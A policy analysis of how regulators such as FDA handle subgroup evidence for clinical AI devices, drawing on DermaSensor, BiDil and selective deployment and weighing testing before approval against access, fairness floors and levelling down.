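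Overall, the device found 95.5% of the 224 cancers and abnormal moles, while the doctors found 83.0%. Its specificity was 20.7%, so it flagged about four out of five harmless lesions for investigation. OncoTherapy Network's *FDA Clears Non-Invasive AI Device for Skin Cancer Detection* reports a company analysis in which sensitivity was 92% in skin types IV to VI and 96% in types I to III. The figure for types IV to VI is based on 48 cancers and has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so it is fair evidence that the device does not fail badly on skin cancers as a whole in people with those skin types.

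The evidence on melanoma, the most dangerous of the three cancers, is much weaker. Of the 12 melanomas and severely abnormal moles in skin types IV to VI, the device found ten and the doctors found eight. FDA called this "suggestive of a margin of safety" over the doctors. But the 95% confidence interval for the device's detection rate runs from 52% to 98%, and a difference of two lesions could easily be due to chance. Only one of the 12 lesions was in type VI skin.

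FDA also reviewed a study in which 77 primary care doctors judged photographs of lesions, first without the device's answer and then with it. Their sensitivity for melanoma rose from 68.8% to 75.4% overall, but for type IV skin it fell from 72.7% to 57.8%. The type IV figures are based on two melanomas, so one wrong answer of "Monitor", followed by some of the doctors, could explain the whole drop. The study included no melanomas in type VI skin.

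FDA treated two groups with little evidence differently. The device found five of the seven melanomas and severely abnormal moles in patients under 40, who are excluded from its intended use. It found ten of the 12 in patients with skin types IV to VI, who are included. The two results are statistically indistinguishable. For the darker skin types, the labelling cautions that less data is available on melanoma and that the decision to refer should rest mainly on the doctor's own concern. In effect, it advises doctors to rely less on the device for these patients, who can still be charged for its use.

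FDA (2024) also required the company to test the device further after it went on sale. The patients had to come from demographic groups representative of the US population, including groups that had few melanomas in the earlier studies.

In the resulting *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study*, the company plans to enrol 396 patients aged 40 or over, of any ethnic group, with a lesion that might be melanoma, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the federal trial registry entry. The entry criteria set no minimum number of patients with darker skin, although the protocol agreed with FDA may do so. BiotechHunter, which also copies the entry, lists two sites, in Morehead City, North Carolina, and New Smyrna Beach, Florida.

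A study of this size cannot settle the question. In FDA's melanoma assessment of the main study, 12 of the 333 lesions in skin types IV to VI (3.6%) were melanomas or severely abnormal moles. If the new study recruits a similar mix of patients with one lesion each, about 109 of the 396 will have types IV to VI, and about four of those will have one. Even if all 396 had darker skin, there would be about 14. Reaching 139 would take nearly 3,900 patients with darker skin, and reaching 30 more than 800.

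The study also excludes lesions on the palms and soles and under the nails, as the main study did, although melanoma in people with dark skin occurs disproportionately there. The labelling warns that the device has not been tested on those sites, so the exclusion matches the intended use, but it means the device cannot help with many of the melanomas that doctors most often miss in Black patients.

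The study began in October 2024, and the company expects to finish collecting its main data on 11 April 2027, more than three years after authorisation. A May 2026 copy of the Decentrialz (2024) entry still listed the study as recruiting, and the company had last updated the record in October 2024. DermaSensor's *Clinical Compendium 2025* (2025), the company's summary of its evidence, includes a study of skin of colour and repeats the label's caution, but does not list the post-market study among its results. No results appear to be public yet. The company does not appear to be late, since the deadline has not passed, but the device has been on sale in the United States since May 2024.

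### A standing rule for similar devices

In March 2026, FDA made this kind of follow-up a general requirement for a related type of device. *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) covers software-aided devices that help dermatologists judge suspicious lesions. These devices previously needed premarket approval (PMA) and can now use the cheaper 510(k) route. DermaSensor is in a separate class because it is for doctors other than dermatologists.

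In exchange for the easier route, FDA set special controls, which are binding. Companies must:

- test the device in patients who represent the intended population by age, body site and skin type
- analyse the device's own performance by subgroup
- give performance for all clinically relevant subgroups in the labelling
- name any groups in which the device may not perform as expected or has not been validated
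- collect data after sale, unless FDA decides from the evidence before sale that this is unnecessary.

This requirement is close to what the 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommends. The device must also find at least 90% of lesions with a high risk of spreading, or the company must justify a lower figure. As FDA describes it, that minimum applies to the device overall and not to each skin type, so a device could meet it while missing many melanomas in dark skin.

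An advisory panel that discussed the plan in July 2022 recommended that companies study all skin types, with some flexibility for groups in which skin cancer is rare, such as combining limited evidence before sale with a required study afterwards. Most members also thought there was not yet enough information to move these devices to the easier route, and several wanted data from everyday use first. FDA disagreed on that point but added the post-market requirement in response.

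FDA expects a company to agree a study plan within 90 days of clearance, enrol its first patient within six months of that, reach half its target after two years and the whole target after three. This timetable is not part of the rule. The DermaSensor study seems to follow it, because its main completion date falls exactly 90 days and 36 months after authorisation. Doctors therefore wait more than three years for the results of a study that keeps to the timetable. FDA does not say how many melanomas in darker skin a study must include. That number matters more than the timetable, because a study with four such melanomas will show very little even if it finishes on time.

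### FDA's request for comment on real-world performance

Most AI devices have no special control of this kind. In September 2025 FDA asked the public how companies and hospitals measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, Yoo and Bailey's summary from the law firm Fenwick, lists the topics: which measures people use, where the data come from, what should trigger a closer look, how doctors' use of the software changes over time, and what hinders monitoring. Differences between patient groups were not a separate topic. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

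The request built on FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, which suggests that manufacturers have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. The plan would describe how the company would detect changes in the software's inputs and in patients' demographics, and how it would respond, possibly by updating the software under a change control plan.

The request does not appear to have led to any new requirement. FDA had not finalised the draft guidance by October 2026, and in its discussion paper on generative AI it only asked for more comments on monitoring. Until FDA finalises something, a developer whose device has no special control or order has no specific duty to check its performance by group after sale.

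### Recurring local validation

Regulators and buyers rely on tests done at other hospitals. Some researchers argue that each hospital should instead validate clinical AI locally and repeat the validation at intervals. A good result elsewhere may not carry over to a different scanner, as ProFound AI's results in Switzerland showed, and it may not last, as Google's mammography team found in London. Local validation would also cover the exempt software and in-house models that the FDA never reviews.

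Testing before use is faster than monitoring afterwards and avoids verification bias. If a hospital runs the software on stored images from the past five years, it does not have to wait 58 months for its 139 cases, because those patients have already been diagnosed. The software's answers also had no influence on who got a biopsy, so patients it would have cleared had the same chance of being diagnosed as they would have had without it. Some bias remains, because the hospital's doctors will have missed cases too. Running the software on new patients without showing doctors its answers also avoids verification bias, which begins once doctors act on those answers.

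After that, a hospital can still monitor some things quickly. In the example above, 240 patients from the group have the test each month. If the software normally flags 10% of them, the margin of error on one month's rate is about 4 points, so a rise to 20% would be obvious at once. A sharp fall in the flag rate or average score for one group or scanner would also be a warning of missed cases, before any were confirmed. Scores were unusually low on the Swiss Philips scanner, for example. But a fall in scores can also mean that healthier patients are coming in, and the hospital needs diagnoses to tell which explanation is right.

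The main objection is that the hospitals that serve underrepresented patients are the least able to do the work. A small hospital needs as many cases as a large one. With 200 eligible patients a month, 60% of them from the group, and the same 1% rate of disease, it sees 1.2 cases a month and needs almost ten years to reach 139. Its archive has too few cases as well. Labelling also costs it ten times as much per patient as it costs a hospital with 2,000 patients a month, and it is less likely to employ anyone who can do the analysis. Such a hospital might give up the software altogether if regulators made local validation compulsory, and would probably use it untested if validation stayed voluntary.

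Hospitals could meet much of this objection by sharing the work. Estimating sensitivity in a group takes many cases, so hospitals could pool their data for that. Each hospital would then check only what is specific to it, such as whether the scores from its own scanners look like those in the pooled data. A small hospital could do that with a few hundred images and no new diagnoses. The vendor is in the best position to pool the data because it already has a connection to every hospital that uses the product, but it would be judging its own software. An independent body would avoid that conflict, but hospitals would have to give it patients' race, scores and later diagnoses.

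## Arguments for and against making subgroup evidence a condition of approval

Evidence collected after a tool goes on sale builds up slowly for small groups, so some doctors and researchers want regulators to require it before approval. Pink Sheet's *Should US FDA Refuse Approval If Women Under-Represented In Clinical Trials?* reports the same argument about drugs. At an FDA public debate on women in clinical trials, Rita Redberg, a cardiologist and chief editor of JAMA Internal Medicine, suggested that FDA refuse to approve drugs with inadequate data on women, or approve them only for men. Ellis Unger, who directed one of FDA's drug offices, agreed that trials needed more women but defended the agency's reluctance to set such a condition.

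### The case for a condition

Redberg complained that she has to treat patients without being able to tell them whether a drug is safe or effective for them. Patients know when they take a drug, but they may not know when software analyzes their scan, and if they don't, they can't refuse it or ask whether anyone tested it on similar people. The company profits from the sale while the patient bears the risk. The best reply is that patients also face a risk without the software, because doctors miss disease too.

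Redberg also argued that companies test what they have to. If FDA turned applications away, she said, companies would suddenly find ways to enrol women. Only 8.7% of FDA's public summaries for clinical AI up to mid-2023 gave results for any subgroup, which supports her argument. Unger answered partly on legal grounds, saying "We have regulations and we have to live by them". He also warned that fixed subgroup sizes could make trials very costly or impossible, because companies plan trials around the whole population to finish quickly and cheaply. Redberg replied that the savings on a trial are small beside the billions spent later on ineffective or dangerous products. Neither wanted a single subgroup percentage for every trial.

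The legal objection is weaker for devices. The FDA can attach special controls to a type of device, and in March 2026 it used them to require subgroup analysis for software for judging skin lesions. Testing on stored images also costs much less than enrolling patients in a drug trial.

The remaining argument concerns trust. In the survey by Alsan and colleagues, 72% of doctors said patients had asked them whether a new medicine would "work in people like me." But enrolment alone can raise trust in a product even when the results don't support it, so a condition justified by trust would have to cover results too.

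### What waiting costs the group

The most serious objection is that requiring this evidence can delay access and so harm the people regulators want to protect. Japan's demand for local drug trials did this when it slowed the arrival of new medicines there. Whether waiting harms a group depends on how the software compares with the care the group gets now.

In an invented example, a health service screens 100,000 members of a group for a cancer that 1,000 of them have. Usual care finds 60% of the cancers and wrongly flags 5% of the people without cancer. A developer offers an AI system that, in its test population, found 90% of cancers and wrongly flagged 10% of people without cancer. That population included hardly anyone from the group, so nobody knows the system's sensitivity in the group.

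| | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 600 | 400 | 4,950 |
| AI, if it finds 90% in the group | 900 | 100 | 9,900 |
| AI, if it finds 75% in the group | 750 | 250 | 9,900 |
| AI, if it finds 50% in the group | 500 | 500 | 9,900 |

At 75%, the AI works much worse for the group than its overall figure suggests, but it still finds 150 more cancers than usual care. A regulator who withheld it until it reached 90% in the group would leave those 150 people undiagnosed in every round of screening. At 50%, the AI finds 100 fewer cancers than usual care, so the group would be better off without it.

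False alarms change the sum. The AI sends 4,950 more healthy people for follow-up tests, which at 75% sensitivity is 33 for each additional cancer. If missing a cancer is w times as bad as raising a false alarm, the AI benefits the group only if its sensitivity there is above

60% + 4,950 ÷ (1,000 × w)

The AI has to find more than 65% of the group's cancers if w is 100, more than 75% if w is 33, and almost 85% if w is 20. Specificity may also differ between groups, as it did for the retinal products in London, and each percentage point of difference adds or removes 990 false alarms.

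Fairness between groups is a separate question. Suppose the group makes up a tenth of the people screened, the cancer is equally common in all groups, and usual care finds 60% of cancers in each. If the AI finds 90% overall and 75% in the group, it finds about 92% in everyone else. Introducing it would benefit every group but also create a 17-point gap. A regulator should compare 75% with 60% when deciding whether the group should have access to the AI now, and with 92% when deciding whether the developer owes the group a better product.

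The question about access also takes far fewer patients to answer. If the AI finds at least 23 of 30 cancers in the group, that is good evidence that its sensitivity is above 60%, because an AI with a sensitivity of 60% would do that well only 4% of the time. An AI with a sensitivity of 90% would pass this test 99% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 50% would almost never pass. An AI at 75% would pass only about half the time, and a larger sample would make it less likely to fail by chance. Telling a sensitivity of 90% from one of 85% takes about 680 diseased patients in each group. Regulators would still need to know what usual care achieves in the group, which they could learn by asking doctors to read the same images, as the researchers in Perth did with Aboriginal patients' retinal photographs.

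### Small companies and rare diseases

Testing each group separately could be too expensive for a small company. If 1% of people have the disease and nobody has sorted the images beforehand, finding 139 cases in each of five groups means labelling 69,500 images, or roughly 2,300 to 17,400 hours of expert work. A company that can start from confirmed cases in hospital archives needs about 1,390 images and at most 350 hours. The amount of work therefore depends mainly on access to archives, which large companies can get more easily. Requiring subgroup evidence without providing shared test sets would probably favour those companies and could leave patients with fewer products to choose from.

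Rarity is a harder problem, though it prevents testing less often than it seems to. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, report that the United States has about 300,000 new cases of breast cancer a year, with one man affected for every 100 women. That is about 3,000 men, so 139 cases would be about 5% of one year's total. The paper also reports 100,000 melanoma cases a year, with one dark-skinned patient for every 30 light-skinned patients, or about 3,200 dark-skinned patients. One company would struggle to collect 139 cases of either kind, but a national archive covering several years might manage it if hospitals had kept suitable images. If a disease affects only a few hundred people in the whole country, nobody can test each group, and a rule would need waivers like those in the law on children's drug studies.

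### BiDil and race as a stand-in

Another objection is that race is a poor guide to why a treatment or software fails. The usual example is BiDil, a heart failure drug that the FDA approved on 23 June 2005 for self-identified Black patients. According to *FDA approves heart failure drug specifically for black patients*, this was the first approval to target a racial group.

FDA refused to approve BiDil, a combination of two older generic drugs, in 1997 because its main evidence came from two 1980s trials that researchers had not designed to meet approval standards. *Medical Management and Device-Based Therapies in Chronic Heart Failure* reports that in the first trial, of 642 patients, 38.7% of those on the combination died, compared with 44.0% on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. After the refusal, the cardiologist Jay Cohn, who had helped design the trials, divided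 the results by race.

Among Black patients in the first trial, 31% of those on the combination died, compared with 44% of those on placebo. Among White patients, the figures were 42% and 44%. But only 49 Black patients had taken the combination, so the 31% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Ellison, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Flaws in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration’s Rationale* (2008), point out that the interaction between race and treatment disappeared once the original researchers adjusted for initial differences between the Black and White patients, such as rates of coronary artery disease. In the second trial, Black and White patients' death rates on the combination were much closer, at 36% and 39%. *Is pharmacogenetics being racialized?* adds that the tablets in the second trial delivered less of one ingredient into the blood than the capsules in the first.

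The next trial enrolled only Black patients, 1,050 in total. All of them continued their existing treatment, and 6.2% of those given BiDil died, compared with 10.2% of those given placebo. The monitoring board stopped the trial early so that everyone could have the drug. This is full population-specific validation and good evidence that BiDil helps Black patients, but it cannot show that BiDil helps them more than others, because the trial enrolled no one else.

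FDA officials defended the design by arguing that an adequate trial in White patients would have needed about 16,000 people, and that waiting for a trial of all races would have delayed a treatment Black patients needed. Ellison and colleagues reply that the 16,000 estimate relied on the same weak subgroup results and on how patients responded before doctors had better heart failure drugs.

Jonathan Kahn, a law professor who co-wrote that critique, gives a commercial explanation in *Race in a Bottle* (Scientific American, 2007). The original patent on using the two drugs together would have expired in 2007, while a second patent, covering use in Black patients, ran until 2020. BiDil cost about six times as much as the two generic drugs. Kahn also worried that doctors would withhold the drug from other patients it might help. Sales were disappointing, and the company stopped promoting BiDil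 in January 2008.

BiDil had strong support among Black doctors and politicians. In Minority Nurse's *BiDil Controversy Continues as FDA Approves First Race-Specific Drug*, Anne Taylor, who led the trial, called the approval an important step against a health disparity and noted that Black Americans aged 45 to 64 were 2.5 times as likely as others to die prematurely from heart failure. The Association of Black Cardiologists answered Kahn under the heading "A Misguided Passion" in Scientific American's *The Association of Black Cardiologists Responds to "Race In A Bottle"*. According to *How to Optimize Goal-Directed Medical Therapy (GDMT) in Patients with Heart Failure*, the 2022 American guideline recommends BiDil's drug combination for African American patients, so doctors still use race to decide who should get it.

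FDA officials called race "a highly imperfect description" of the traits that make patients differ. That is a strong argument against using race to decide who gets a treatment, but a weaker one against a subgroup test, where race only determines how researchers sort the results. A performance gap caused by scanners would still show up in results by race, and sorting the same results by scanner would point the developer to the cause.

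The case also shows that a label can mislead. Kahn observes that when companies test a drug mainly on White people, FDA does not label it "white." A label for AI could avoid this confusion by giving the number of patients with the disease in each group and the software's results for them, without implying that the software works differently in untested groups.

### Selective deployment

Companies can avoid having to provide evidence for a group by excluding that group from the product's intended use. Vandersluis and Savulescu defend a similar approach, under strict limits. They write that when an algorithm may work badly for an underrepresented group, its developer can delay it for everyone, release it to everyone, or release it only to the groups in which it works well. They call the third option selective deployment.

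Their first case is a University of Cambridge tool that predicts how women with breast cancer will do under different treatments. Its developers used records of almost a million women and left men out. Vandersluis and Savulescu think this was right because delaying the tool for everyone would have helped nobody. Women benefited at once, and men were no worse off than before. Predictions based on a few men's records might have led to men getting the wrong treatment.

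Melanoma is a harder case because people with dark skin have suffered historic injustice, including in medical research. Vandersluis and Savulescu use the example of DermAssist, a Google smartphone app whose underlying model covered 26 skin conditions. Only 46 of the 16,530 images used to train the model showed the darkest skin type, and only one of the 4,146 used to validate it. Nobody has published how the app performs in use, so their argument is hypothetical. If the app raised more false alarms in dark skin but still led to more effective treatment, they would release it to everyone, with accurate figures for each group. If it did people with dark skin more harm than good, they would see a strong case for releasing it only to light-skinned patients while the developer urgently collected more data. In the meantime, they would give the excluded patients easier and cheaper access to a doctor's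 diagnosis.

A critic might compare withholding clinical AI from underrepresented groups with turning people away from an emergency room because of their race. Vandersluis and Savulescu answer that a hospital can admit people by changing its policy, but a policy change cannot produce an accurate algorithm when the data do not exist. They concede that the data may be missing because nobody tried to collect them, and that a company as rich as Google has less excuse than a university team. *Generalization*, a paper on patient-facing clinical AI, warns that developers who choose whom to exclude by social categories such as race, rather than by biological differences, may repeat past exclusion while presenting it as scientific.

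Vandersluis and Savulescu acknowledge that their approach could give companies less reason to collect data from minorities, since a company could sell a cheaper "majority" version on a vague promise to include minorities later. They want regulators to check that each exclusion has a good scientific reason and that the company carries out a plan to end it on time. The approach also depends on identifying who belongs to the excluded group, which is difficult for people of mixed ancestry. Where that is impossible, they favour delaying deployment. They limit their conclusions to rare conditions and say that diseases such as diabetes, which is common in darker-skinned people and for which data are plentiful, raise different questions.

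The DermaSensor case suggests the worry about incentives is justified. Both the device's label and its required follow-up study leave out people under 40. The label may protect them from a doubtful test, but the study will not produce evidence that could end their exclusion.

### Equality by making results worse

Regulators could instead require that a product work equally well in every group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) explain in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that this can backfire, because developers can close a gap by worsening results for the better-served group instead of improving them for the worse-served group. Common methods for making algorithms fair tend to cause this "levelling down".

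They illustrate this with an imaginary model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases in Black patients than in White patients. To narrow the gap, the developer changes some Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", starting with those the model is least sure about. This finds more of their cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point the false alarms become unacceptable, and a gap remains. The developer can still remove it by changing some White patients from "high risk" to "low risk", but this leaves those patients without follow-up and doesn't help any Black patients.

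Developers often level down without intending to, because their methods look for the most accurate model that treats the groups equally. Changing decisions on borderline cases in both groups loses less accuracy than closing the gap only by improving results for the worse-served group. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and conclude that levelling down is a natural result of strictly enforcing equality. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that the best achievable accuracy may differ between groups in a given dataset, so levelling down is sometimes the only way standard fairness methods can equalise performance.

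In the screening example, the 900,000 people outside the group have 9,000 cancers, of which the AI finds about 8,250. If it found only 75% of cancers both inside and outside the group, it would miss about 1,500 more cancers outside the group and still find the same 750 inside it. A rule that only limits the gap between groups would accept this result. FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters avoids the crudest version of this problem by limiting total error as well as the gap.

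Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead, such as a sensitivity that the software must reach in every group. The minimum is hard to choose. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2025) suggests using the existing standard of care. In its example, trained graders find 90% of serious diabetic eye disease, and an algorithm finds 97% in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. A strict egalitarian would forbid the algorithm because it creates inequality. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off could accept it because the worst-off gain, but would still want the developer to improve it. Someone who thinks justice requires only a decent minimum for everyone would see nothing unjust.

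If the algorithm finds only 89% of cases in the ethnic group, fewer than graders already find, using it on that group is wrong under all these views. Muralidharan and colleagues think that regulators should impose only moral demands that nobody could reasonably reject, and the demand not to fall below the standard of care meets that test. The public also seems divided about equality. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* finds conflicting preferences and suggests balancing accuracy against equal impact.

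A minimum based on a group's current care can be too low if that care is poor. Suppose usual care finds 40% of cancers in one group and 60% in everyone else. An AI that finds 50% in that group would improve on its current care but still find a smaller share of cancers than usual care finds in others. Rejecting the AI would mean missing 10 more of every 100 cancers in the group, but accepting it as good enough would set the lowest standard for the patients with the worst care. A regulator could allow the AI to be sold if it at least matches the group's current care, and set the level others get as a target for the company to meet by a fixed date.

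### Five forms of rule

The table compares several forms a condition of approval could take, using products from earlier sections to show what each would have caught.

| Form of rule | Cost to the developer | Delay | Enforcement | What it would have caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure of case numbers and results by group | Low if records give patients' groups | Days or weeks | Easy, since a reviewer can see a missing figure | The groups that most AI device summaries left out |
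| Minimum number of diseased patients in each group | Low with stored cases, high without | Weeks to years | Easy, since a reviewer can count | DermaSensor's reliance on 12 melanomas and abnormal moles in darker skin |
| Performance floor in each group | As for minimum numbers, plus any redesign | As above, longer for products that fail | Strong, since the regulator can refuse the product | DRISTi's sensitivity of 83.9% in Black patients, if the floor were 85% |
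| Restricted labelling | Very low | None for other groups, possibly permanent for this one | Weak, since doctors can use a product outside its label | Groups with too little evidence, but no failure in a group on the label |
| Conditional clearance with a deadline | Moderate, but after sales begin | None | Weak, unless authorisation lapses at the deadline | Failures large enough for the follow-up study to detect |

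Disclosure is the cheapest option, and it could help hospitals choose a better product. In London, for example, a buyer with the figures for Black patients could have chosen EyeArt over Retmarker. But disclosure cannot produce evidence about a group the developer never tested, and a small hospital may have nobody to interpret the figures.

Requiring a minimum number of patients from each subgroup fills that gap but does not stop a company from selling a product with bad results. A performance floor would prevent that, but a product can pass by luck in a group with ten cases. The floor therefore also needs either a minimum number of patients or a confidence requirement like the one in FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters.

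Restricted labelling and conditional clearance both avoid delay for most patients. Restricted labelling is better when there is good reason to fear that the software is worse than usual care for an underrepresented group, and conditional clearance is better when the software is probably an improvement for them but nobody has confirmed this. Companies have left some follow-up studies unfinished for more than a decade, so a deadline would have little effect unless a company that missed it lost permission to market the product for that group.

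None of the five would have caught the algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness, because it predicted cost equally well for Black and White patients. To catch that problem, a reviewer has to ask whether the reference standard means the same thing in every group. The five also would not apply to software that the regulator never reviews.

Subgroup requirements can also conflict with adapting software to one hospital. *What does it mean for a clinical AI to be just* points out that tailoring a model to the local population may make it less effective for patients from outside it. A minimum performance level for each group would limit that loss, if the hospital retested the model after adapting it.

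### Varying the rule

How long a group should wait for a test depends on the chance that the AI would fail it. As a rough illustration, suppose that the AI in the screening example either works in the group and finds 75% of cancers, or fails and finds 50%, and that nobody notices a failure after release. If p is the chance of failure, releasing the AI untested finds on average 150 − 250p more cancers per round than usual care. Testing first, and releasing the AI only if it works, finds on average 150(1 − p) more per round once the test is over. The table ignores false alarms and assumes that the test is always right.

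| Chance that the AI fails in the group | Extra cancers found per round if released untested | Extra cancers found per round if tested first | Rounds needed to make up for waiting one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 138 | 143 | 28 |
| 20% | 100 | 120 | 5 |
| 50% | 25 | 75 | Half a round |

If the chance of failure is 5%, the benefits of waiting a full round would take 28 rounds to make up for the delay, and hospitals would have replaced the software by then. At 50%, the benefits would make up for the delay almost immediately. Above 60%, releasing the AI untested would be worse on average than usual care. A regulator should therefore demand more evidence before sale when there is a specific reason to expect a problem, such as a sensor that shines light through skin or training data that include hardly anyone from the group.

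Having no such reason is weaker evidence, since experts could not have predicted how much the retinal products in London differed. But none of those eight products fell below 80% in any of the three ethnic groups, so gaps of several points may be much more common than outright failures.

Higher risk also favours testing first. If the AI had a 20% chance of failing and found only 30% of the group's cancers when it failed, testing first would make up for the wait after one round instead of five. The case for testing first is also stronger for software that acts without a doctor checking its answers, because nobody would catch its mistakes. Disclosure may be enough for a tool that only sorts scans by urgency and leaves a doctor to read every one.

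Testing on stored data can nearly remove the conflict between testing and access. If a round of screening takes a year, a test on archived images takes a month, and the software has a 20% chance of failing in the group, waiting for the test leads to about eight missed cancers on average, and the test then prevents 20 misses a year. For software that reads images, a regulator could reasonably require a test on 30 diseased patients from each sizeable group before sale, and on a larger sample by a fixed date afterwards.

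If no archive exists, or if earlier treatment has altered the records, as with sepsis alarms, a test before sale could take years. Conditional clearance then makes more sense if the product is unlikely to fail in the group. If it is likely to fail, the label should exclude the group, and the company should have to study that group as a condition of selling the product to everyone else.
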